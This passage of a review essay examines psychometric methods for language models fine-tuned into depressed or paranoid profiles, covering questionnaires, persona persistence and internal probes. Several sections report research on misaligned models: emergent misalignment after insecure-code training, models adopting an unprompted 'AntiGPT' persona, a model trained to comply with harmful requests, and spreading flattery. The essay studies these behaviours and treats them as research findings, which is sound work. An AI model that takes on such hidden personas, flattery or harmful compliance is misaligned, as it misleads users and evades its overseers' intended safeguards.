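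This is probably because the models were too consistent across scales as well as within them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may turn a profile into one general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer different subscales in the same direction. The warning still applies when the extra consistency stays within each scale, as it could in a model that has learned to recognize depression items.

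The audit also shows that good statistics of this kind don't require a language model. A program without one, which copied the answer frequencies and correlations of 163 other employees, scored 0.82 on the audit's overall measure of similarity to people, compared with 0.81 for the best language model.

Neither statistic corrects for the response format. If all the items share a rating scale, the habit m is present in every item, and only a different method can remove it.

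### Sentence completions in the depression and paranoia experiment

As a second method, Milano and Marocco took openings such as "I feel" and "People are" from the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a test in which people finish sentences in their own words, and looked at the model's probabilities for the next word. This test has no list of options, and its format differs from the one used in training.

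They summarized the results with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. For models with next-word probabilities P and Q, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) ln(Q(w)/M(w)),

where M is the average of P and Q and the sums run over the words w. These are the Qwen models' divergences from the healthy-trained baseline, with 95% confidence intervals:

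| Qwen model | Psychological openings | Factual openings |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 0.23 [0.16, 0.30] | 0.10 [0.06, 0.14] |
| Paranoid | 0.27 [0.18, 0.36] | 0.11 [0.07, 0.15] |
| General negativity | 0.20 [0.14, 0.26] | not reported |
| Random choices | 0.15 [0.12, 0.18] | not reported |
| Healthy | 0.06 [0.03, 0.09] | not reported |

The depressed, paranoid and generally negative models all diverged from the healthy one by similar amounts, with overlapping intervals. Even a model trained on random choices diverged about two-thirds as much as the depressed one. The healthy model's divergence of 0.06 is puzzling, because a model's divergence from itself is 0. Milano and Marocco do not explain this figure, which may come from comparing the healthy model with the original model or with a second healthy one.

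Training also caused divergence on the factual openings. In Qwen, this was a little over 40% of the divergence on psychological openings after either kind of training. The paranoid Llama model is the clearest case of a change concentrated in psychological content, with a divergence of 0.06 on factual openings and 0.18 on psychological ones. But each average is based on only ten openings.

These figures confirm that training changed what the models write, which is more than a questionnaire could show. They can't confirm that the depressed and paranoid models changed in different ways, because the divergence has no direction. An invented example with three possible words after "I feel" makes this clear:

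| Next word | Healthy | Depressed | Paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| sad | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| watched | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both trained models diverge from the healthy one by 0.16, although one has become sad and the other suspicious. If both had become sad, both figures would still be 0.16. Comparing the depressed and paranoid models with each other would distinguish these cases, because their divergence is 0.20 in the table and would be 0 if both had become sad. Milano and Marocco do not report that comparison.

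After "I feel", the healthy model's most probable words were "grateful", "excited" and "good", while the depressed model's were "tired", "sad" and "nothing", which fit depression well. For the paranoid models, the paper highlights "death" and "dying", which are dark but don't especially suggest paranoia. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, a fine-tuned model produced complaints about a silent boss and friends who spread rumours. These are much closer to paranoia, but the question was leading, and the paper gives no answer from the depressed model for comparison.

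A better analysis would need no new training. Raters who don't know which model produced which words could sort the likely completions into depressed, suspicious, otherwise negative and other. The researcher would then add up each model's probability for each group. If the depressed model put 0.30 on depressed words and 0.04 on suspicious ones, and the paranoid model put 0.08 on depressed words and 0.25 on suspicious ones, the double dissociation would hold in free completions too. Single words may be too short to express suspicion. "People are watching" could begin a sentence about television, for example, so rating whole sentences would be safer.

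### Self-reports and observed behaviour

Other studies have checked questionnaire scores against behaviour, with mostly discouraging results. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, examined whether earlier studies failed because their questionnaires were written for people. He wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five reliable factors, with alphas of at least 0.93.

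He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A panel of three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, urges caution) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
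| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings don't explain this, since people and judge models largely agreed about which models were guarded, while the models' self-reports had no clear relation to either group's ratings. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but left those for the other four factors between −0.18 and 0.26.

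Two further results bear on the choice of a second method. Contreras also wrote multiple-choice scenarios for the same behaviours, but the models' rankings on these were unrelated to their ratings on direct statements (average correlation −0.07), so even two questionnaire formats can disagree. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same replies. With 25 models this difference is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to rely on a language model as the only rater. The judge and tested models may apply similar standards of helpfulness.

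Jung and colleagues found a similar gap with questionnaires written for people. Across their 17 models, scores on the tests correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores. But the sexism scores did not predict sexist wording in reference letters, nor did the racism scores predict biased housing recommendations. Some of the correlations between scores and behavior were negative, so in those cases models with lower bias scores tended to behave in a more biased way.

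The most favourable evidence comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues' *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; revised journal version 2025). They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They combined 50 short biographies with five versions of the instructions and five of the answer scale to make 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait reached 0.90 in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o but was close to zero in models without instruction training.

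Same-trait correlations had to exceed different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average. The gap was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo had strong convergence, at 0.84, almost as good as the others, but its gap was only 0.28, so its scores for different traits must have correlated at about 0.56.

The two questionnaires differ in length and origin, but both ask for ratings of statements, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms they are hardly different methods. If a model tends to rate statements a certain way on both, that could raise the agreement between their scores. Serapio-García and colleagues also looked beyond questionnaires. They prompted models to have a trait at different levels and report that this changed the social media posts the models wrote.

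### What would reconcile these results

The favourable and unfavourable studies differ in where the variation between respondents comes from. Contreras compared models in their default state. These models have all had similar training as assistants and may differ little in the traits he measured. Serapio-García and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues varied the prompt between respondents. Each respondent kept the same biography or persona across measures, so it could shape all of them. High agreement in the prompted studies is therefore compatible with low agreement in the unprompted one.

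Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested two more explanations: that the questions are too general, and that the questionnaire and the behaviour usually take place in separate conversations. They gave 11 models questions about either the Big Five or a specific intention, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, then observed their behaviour. Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with risk-taking, flattery and honesty, about as strong as in people. Answers to the Big Five questions did not predict any of these behaviours.

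Part of that agreement arose because the model could see its own answers. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for flattery fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive link overall. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier across conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine. This is evidence that the lack of variation between default models does not fully explain the missing link.

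Fine-tuned models offer a cleaner test than prompted ones, because training creates large differences without leaving a description in the prompt. A researcher could train five depressed, five paranoid, five generally negative and five healthy versions of one model. Each version would take the questionnaires and, in new conversations, reply to everyday messages, such as one from a friend who has cancelled dinner. Clinicians would rate each reply separately for depression and for paranoia, without knowing which model wrote it.

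The researcher should compare group averages here rather than compute one correlation matrix across all 20 models, because the correlations would depend on how many models of each kind the researcher trained. If the matrix included only the depressed and paranoid models, for instance, depression and paranoia scores would have a strong negative correlation by design.

If both the clinicians' ratings and the questionnaires showed the depressed models scoring higher on depression and lower on paranoia than the paranoid models, the list format could not explain the profile. The weak correlations that Contreras found would then seem more likely to come from comparing models that are too alike. If the clinicians found both groups just gloomy, the training would have taught the models to make specific choices on lists but only changed their general tone elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found a similar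 split between their new questionnaire and the established self-report scales.

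## Whether a specific profile shows a stable trait

Even if the clinicians agree with the questionnaires, and five depressed models turn out gloomier and less suspicious than five paranoid ones, it would be premature to say that the first five have a depressive trait. Their gloom might disappear after fifty messages about cooking, or as soon as someone tells them to stop being gloomy.

Researchers can make four claims about a trained model, and each needs more evidence than the one before it:

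| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The answers changed. | Scores from before training or from a control model |
| They changed selectively. | Comparison scales that stay low, and a control for general negativity |
| The change holds across situations and time. | Tests in new settings, after long conversations, under contrary instructions and after further training |
| A lasting disposition inside the model causes it. | An internal change that drives questionnaire answers, choices and free writing together |

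A profile across several scales can show that a model's answers changed and, with good controls, that they changed selectively. It can't show that the change lasts, because all the scores come from one version of the model answering short prompts. It also can't identify the cause, since quite different internal changes could produce the same scores.

Milano and Marocco write of "a stable behavioral profile" and "personality-like structure", but they did not test persistence, reversal or internal representations. They defend not testing internal representations by pointing out that psychologists also infer disorders from behaviour without looking at the brain. That is reasonable, but a clinician who diagnoses a personality disorder also needs evidence that the pattern is long-standing, and they provide no such evidence for their profile.

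### Traits and states

Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting tendencies such as wariness, from states, which are temporary conditions such as fear after a burglary. The BDI is much closer to a measure of a state. Its questions cover the past two weeks at most, which suits it to tracking an episode of depression. If someone scores 35 in March and 6 in September, the natural conclusion is that they have recovered, not that their personality has changed. So even in people, a high BDI score isn't a trait score. The GPTS covers the past month, although Milano and Marocco based their paranoia scenarios on a personality disorder, which is lasting by definition.

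Researchers can separate traits from states in people by testing them again later. Waiting doesn't change a language model, whose weights stay the same between conversations. Milano and Marocco read their scores directly from answer probabilities, so the depressed Qwen model should score the same 0.88 on the same prompt a year later.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so retest agreement is nearly perfect whatever the answers mean. The paper also notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable over about four months and two versions of the model, but shifted when a prompt assigned it a character. A useful retest therefore has to change something besides the date, such as the prompt.

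### Repeated questionnaires

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* whether models, like humans, show stable traits and changeable symptoms. They gave 11 questionnaires to 22 models in their default state, with three runs at each of two or three temperature settings. Each prompt contained a complete questionnaire in Russian and told the model it was human.

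Fedorinina and colleagues measured instability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores divided by their average. The depression and anxiety scales, including the BDI, were the least stable. Two broad personality questionnaires, the 16PF and the BFI-2, were among the most stable. They note that this matches research on people, whose symptoms are generally less stable than their traits.

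The choice of variability measure may account for much of this. Suppose a model scores 2, 4 and 6 out of 100 on depression, and 58, 60 and 62 on openness. The standard deviation is 2 in both cases, but the coefficient of variation is 50% for depression and 3% for openness. Models that usually score low on symptom scales will look unstable on them by the second measure simply because their mean scores are small.

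Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because some scales with higher averages, including the BDI, also had coefficients above 200%. However, with nine runs or fewer, a coefficient can exceed 200% only if one run accounts for more than half of the total score. The highest value in the study, 300%, is what nine runs give when eight score zero and one doesn't. The high coefficients therefore look more like the result of an occasional unusual set of answers than of a changing mood.

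Even if the pattern is real, it may have a different cause than it does in people. People's symptoms change because episodes begin and end, whereas the repeated runs are separate samples from the same unchanged model. Three runs per setting is also too few to estimate variability well, and the results may not carry over to other languages. The study also didn't include models trained to be depressed, whose BDI scores would be far from zero.

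Fine-tuning can itself make a model's answers less repeatable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how stable a model's answers were when it was asked the same question repeatedly in the same persona. Stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. Researchers therefore need to compare a depressed model's retest results with those of a healthy-trained model. Otherwise, they may blame depression training for instability that comes from fine-tuning itself.

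### Repeatable but wrong, and the choice of baseline

A highly repeatable score isn't necessarily accurate. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, prompted six models to play five patients from published case reports. Each simulated patient described a day's eating, a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake, and a corporate lunch, then filled in an eating disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. The researchers repeated this about 50 times per condition.

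For five of the six models, scores varied by only 2–4% of their average. But all six overstated severity, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. The mildest real patient scored 2.64, and the models playing her scored between 4.08 and 5.37. The models gave near-maximum answers about body shape and weight for every patient, and only their answers about dietary restraint differed clearly between patients. Haase and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced a stereotype very consistently.

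Four of the models also did the task without a persona, and again as a healthy 25-year-old woman who is comfortable with her body. These are the average self-reported scores:

| Model | Eating-disorder persona | No persona | Healthy persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 5.32 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.89 | 2.59 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.47 | 4.33 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.47 | 5.45 | 0.00 |

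Without a persona, the models' scores ranged over nearly the whole scale. In the most striking case, the eating-disorder persona raised Gemini's score by 0.02 compared with no persona and by 5.47 compared with the healthy persona. Haase and colleagues attribute the high scores without a persona to the task, since talking at length about food, guilt and leftover cake may lead a model to produce the kind of text in which eating disorders appear.

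An untouched model's score can depend on what comes before the questionnaire, so it is not a neutral zero point. A researcher should test the model with the questionnaire alone, and again after any task that the trained models do first. The healthy persona gives a steadier baseline, but comparing against it shows how far apart two assigned characters are, not how far the eating-disorder prompt moved the model from its usual behaviour. The same is true of Milano and Marocco's healthy-trained baseline, so it is best to report the untouched and healthy scores side by side.

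### Fine-tuned models and role-playing models

Milano and Marocco argue that their fine-tuned models are doing more than acting, mainly by comparing them with a prompted model. When they told the original Qwen model to "act paranoid", it broke character to add a disclaimer that, as an AI, it was not really experiencing paranoia, and it urged the user to seek professional help. The fine-tuned model complained about its boss and friends without any such disclaimer. Milano and Marocco conclude that paranoia had become its default response pattern rather than a performance.

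A trained profile is plausibly more stable than a prompted one, because a prompted role depends on an instruction in the conversation, while fine-tuned weights affect every conversation, including those that never mention paranoia. Feng and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their prompted personas strongly changed how three models rated themselves but barely changed which words the models associated with different social groups. However, those associations were already close to the most biased level possible, so a persona had little room to strengthen them.

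But Milano and Marocco compare the fine-tuned model with the prompted one only by quoting answers, and they give no BDI or GPTS scores for the prompted model. They hypothesized that fine-tuned paranoia would be more persistent than prompted paranoia, but they did not test this. The missing disclaimers could also have other explanations.

One possible explanation for the missing disclaimers is that training weakened the model's habit of refusing or adding warnings. Practice at answering with only a number could do this regardless of what the numbers meant. The healthy-trained and random-choice models had the same practice, so a researcher could test this explanation by telling them to act paranoid. If they also leave out the disclaimers, the training format is probably the reason.

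In the eating-disorder study, GPT 5.4 without a persona typically pointed out that it had no body, then wrote a sample account that included guilt after overeating. It scored itself exactly 0.00 in 47 of 50 runs, but other models that read its accounts gave them an average of 1.89. Removing the habit of disclaiming might have raised the score it gave itself without changing what it wrote about food.

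A learned rule for selecting answers could explain high questionnaire scores, but not the complaints about the boss. The hardest alternative to rule out is that fine-tuning stored a role in the weights, making permanent what an instruction to act paranoid does for one conversation. Models seem to have the material for such roles long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for several traits early in a model's pretraining and found that they still steered the finished model.

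Wang and colleagues found more direct signs of role-playing in versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that they had rewarded for giving bad advice. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", although no prompt had assigned them that character.

A role is worth distinguishing from a trait only because the two lead to different predictions. Otherwise, a role that never ends could simply be called a trait. A model that is playing a part should be able to drop it when told to, and should lose it when the conversation contains enough other material. If the model's ordinary behaviour has changed, the profile should persist in both cases, because the model has no other behaviour to return to.

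### Instructions to drop the character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained personas persist when a model is told to drop them. They fine-tuned three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful and poetic ones. The models then answered 500 prompts with an added instruction, such as to ignore any role-play and answer in line with their real identity. A classifier trained to recognize the 11 personas predicted the model's persona from each reply.

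The fine-tuned personas were the easiest to recognize on average. Prompt-only personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up much better than prompting in two of the models but did poorly in Qwen.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user asked to hear more, and the fine-tuned model continued. The classifier's accuracy score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. When Maiya and colleagues left out the last stage of training, in which the models learned from 12,000 texts they had written while reflecting or conversing in character, the score fell to 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. Milano and Marocco's models learned only to output a digit, so there is little reason to assume that they would do as well on this test.

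Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how much of a trained behaviour a contrary instruction removes. They trained Qwen3-4B to comply with harmful requests, which raised its compliance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26%. The original model never complied under the same prompt.

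The equivalent test would give the BDI to the depressed Qwen model, the healthy model, and the original model prompted to act depressed, and instruct all three to answer as a contented person. If the fine-tuned depressed model still scores higher than the prompted one, that would be the first numerical evidence for Milano and Marocco's contrast.

The researcher should also vary the system prompt in less pointed ways. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. The further the training prompt was from the model's default character, the less the behaviour tended to spread to other prompts. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the behaviour was confined was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. A trained profile that appears under one system prompt may therefore be absent under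 another.

### Long conversations

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, provide a practical way to test persistence over long conversations. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds in which seven models played fictional characters, and made ten shortened versions of each dialogue by cutting it off at evenly spaced points. They added the test questions to each shortened version, so the questions could not influence the rest of the dialogue.

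As the dialogues grew longer, the models' Big Five scores moved away from those of the assigned character and towards those of the same model with no character assigned, especially in conversations about practical tasks such as planning a trip. All the dialogues fitted well within the models' input limits, so the character description was still in the input.

Shorter tests can miss this. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-reports of simulated people with ADHD hardly changed between turns 6 and 18. The scores of the eating-disorder personas drifted by no more than 0.22 points over nine exchanges, mostly upwards, which took them further from the real patients' scores.

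These were all prompted personas. For trained ones, the results are mixed:

- *EduPersona* (2025) reports that three models fine-tuned to play students kept their traits after the explicit persona prompts had gone, but the test lasted only ten turns.
- *Point of Order* (2025) simulated participants in civic meetings and tracked how recognizable each speaker remained. The average drift was 0.080 with fine-tuning and 0.128 with prompts alone, and fine-tuning reduced the drift in 12 of 18 comparisons.
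- In *OSPD* (2026), the consistency of characters trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the general method Milano and Marocco used, fell from 82 to 60 between 10 and 60 turns. A method that trained the model on its own long dialogues lost only about 5 points.

Fine-tuning seems to slow the drift without reliably preventing it. To test whether this holds for clinical profiles, a researcher could give the BDI and GPTS to the depressed, paranoid and healthy models after 0, 10, 50 and 100 rounds of conversation about recipes and travel. If the depressed model writes its own side of the conversation, its earlier gloomy replies stay in its context and may make later ones gloomy too. A second version of the test, with all the earlier replies taken from the healthy model, would remove that influence.

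Describing an event to the model is another way to check whether a profile is only a temporary state. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured the Big Five scores of simulated people before and after a life event, and also retested them without one. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the two models that Milano and Marocco fine-tuned, the average change was 0.025 on the plain retest and 0.205 after the event. All eight models in the study changed more after an event than on a plain retest. If good news sharply lowers a depressed model's BDI score, the profile is behaving more like a mood than a trait. The plain retest is needed for comparison because some change would occur even without the event.

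### New situations and further training

A trait should also appear in situations that the training didn't cover. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this in five models, including both of those that Milano and Marocco used. They trained the models to give unsafe advice or to flatter, in one field at a time, and tested them in others. The rates in the trained and untrained fields approximately followed

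Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where p is the share of replies that show the behaviour and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.90 becomes 1.28. The slope β expresses how strongly the rate in the new field follows the rate in the trained one. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. At 90% for medical advice, the figure for home repairs would be 61%.

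Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. For unsafe advice, the slope depended much more on which layers the researchers trained. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. Behaviours therefore carry over to different degrees.

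Milano and Marocco call their shifts "context-general", but they drew the training scenarios from 20 areas of life, including work, money and housework, so few everyday situations were really new to the models. Training on 15 areas and testing on the other five would give a direct estimate of how far the depressed choices spread.

Further training is a harsher test. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and retrained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly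 suppress the broad effect, while examples from the original field more effectively undo what the model learned.

A researcher could do the same with the depressed model, training one copy on healthy reactions and another on something unrelated, such as correct cooking advice, and giving both the BDI every few steps. If the cooking advice alone lowers the score, the profile shouldn't be called lasting. If healthy reactions lower it quickly, the result is harder to interpret, because that training directly rewards the opposite answers. The researcher could compare the number of examples this reversal takes with the number it takes to make a healthy model depressed. The researcher should also retest the model on the original training scenarios, since the BDI score may recover while the preference for withdrawn reactions remains.

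### Probes of internal activity

Showing that a disposition inside the model causes its answers requires evidence from the model's internal activity, which can reveal things that behaviour doesn't. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into otherwise good training data, the feature for morally dubious characters became clearly more active with as little as 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero.

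Zhao and colleagues replaced part of a trained model's internal activity with that of the untrained model. When the model's habit of mentioning goblins was tied to one system prompt, replacing the activity at that prompt's tokens reduced the mentions. When the habit had spread widely, it depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. The same method could show whether the depressed model's answers depend on the questionnaire's instructions or on something present in every reply.

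*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default assistant character to a direction in its internal activity, and reports that some natural conversations push the model away from the assistant end. A researcher could also track the depressed model's position along this direction, and along separate directions for depression and paranoia, while it handles requests unrelated to mood. A shift that appears only during questionnaires would be evidence against a general disposition.

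To test whether the depression direction causes the depressed profile, the researcher would subtract it from the model's activity and repeat all the tests. If the results share one underlying disposition, the BDI answers, the choices in everyday scenarios and the free writing should all become healthier together, while arithmetic stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers and often did little in early or late ones, so a failure at one layer would be weak evidence against a shared disposition. If the subtraction worked, the researcher would still need to repeat it in models from separate training runs, because each run might have produced the depressed profile in a different way.
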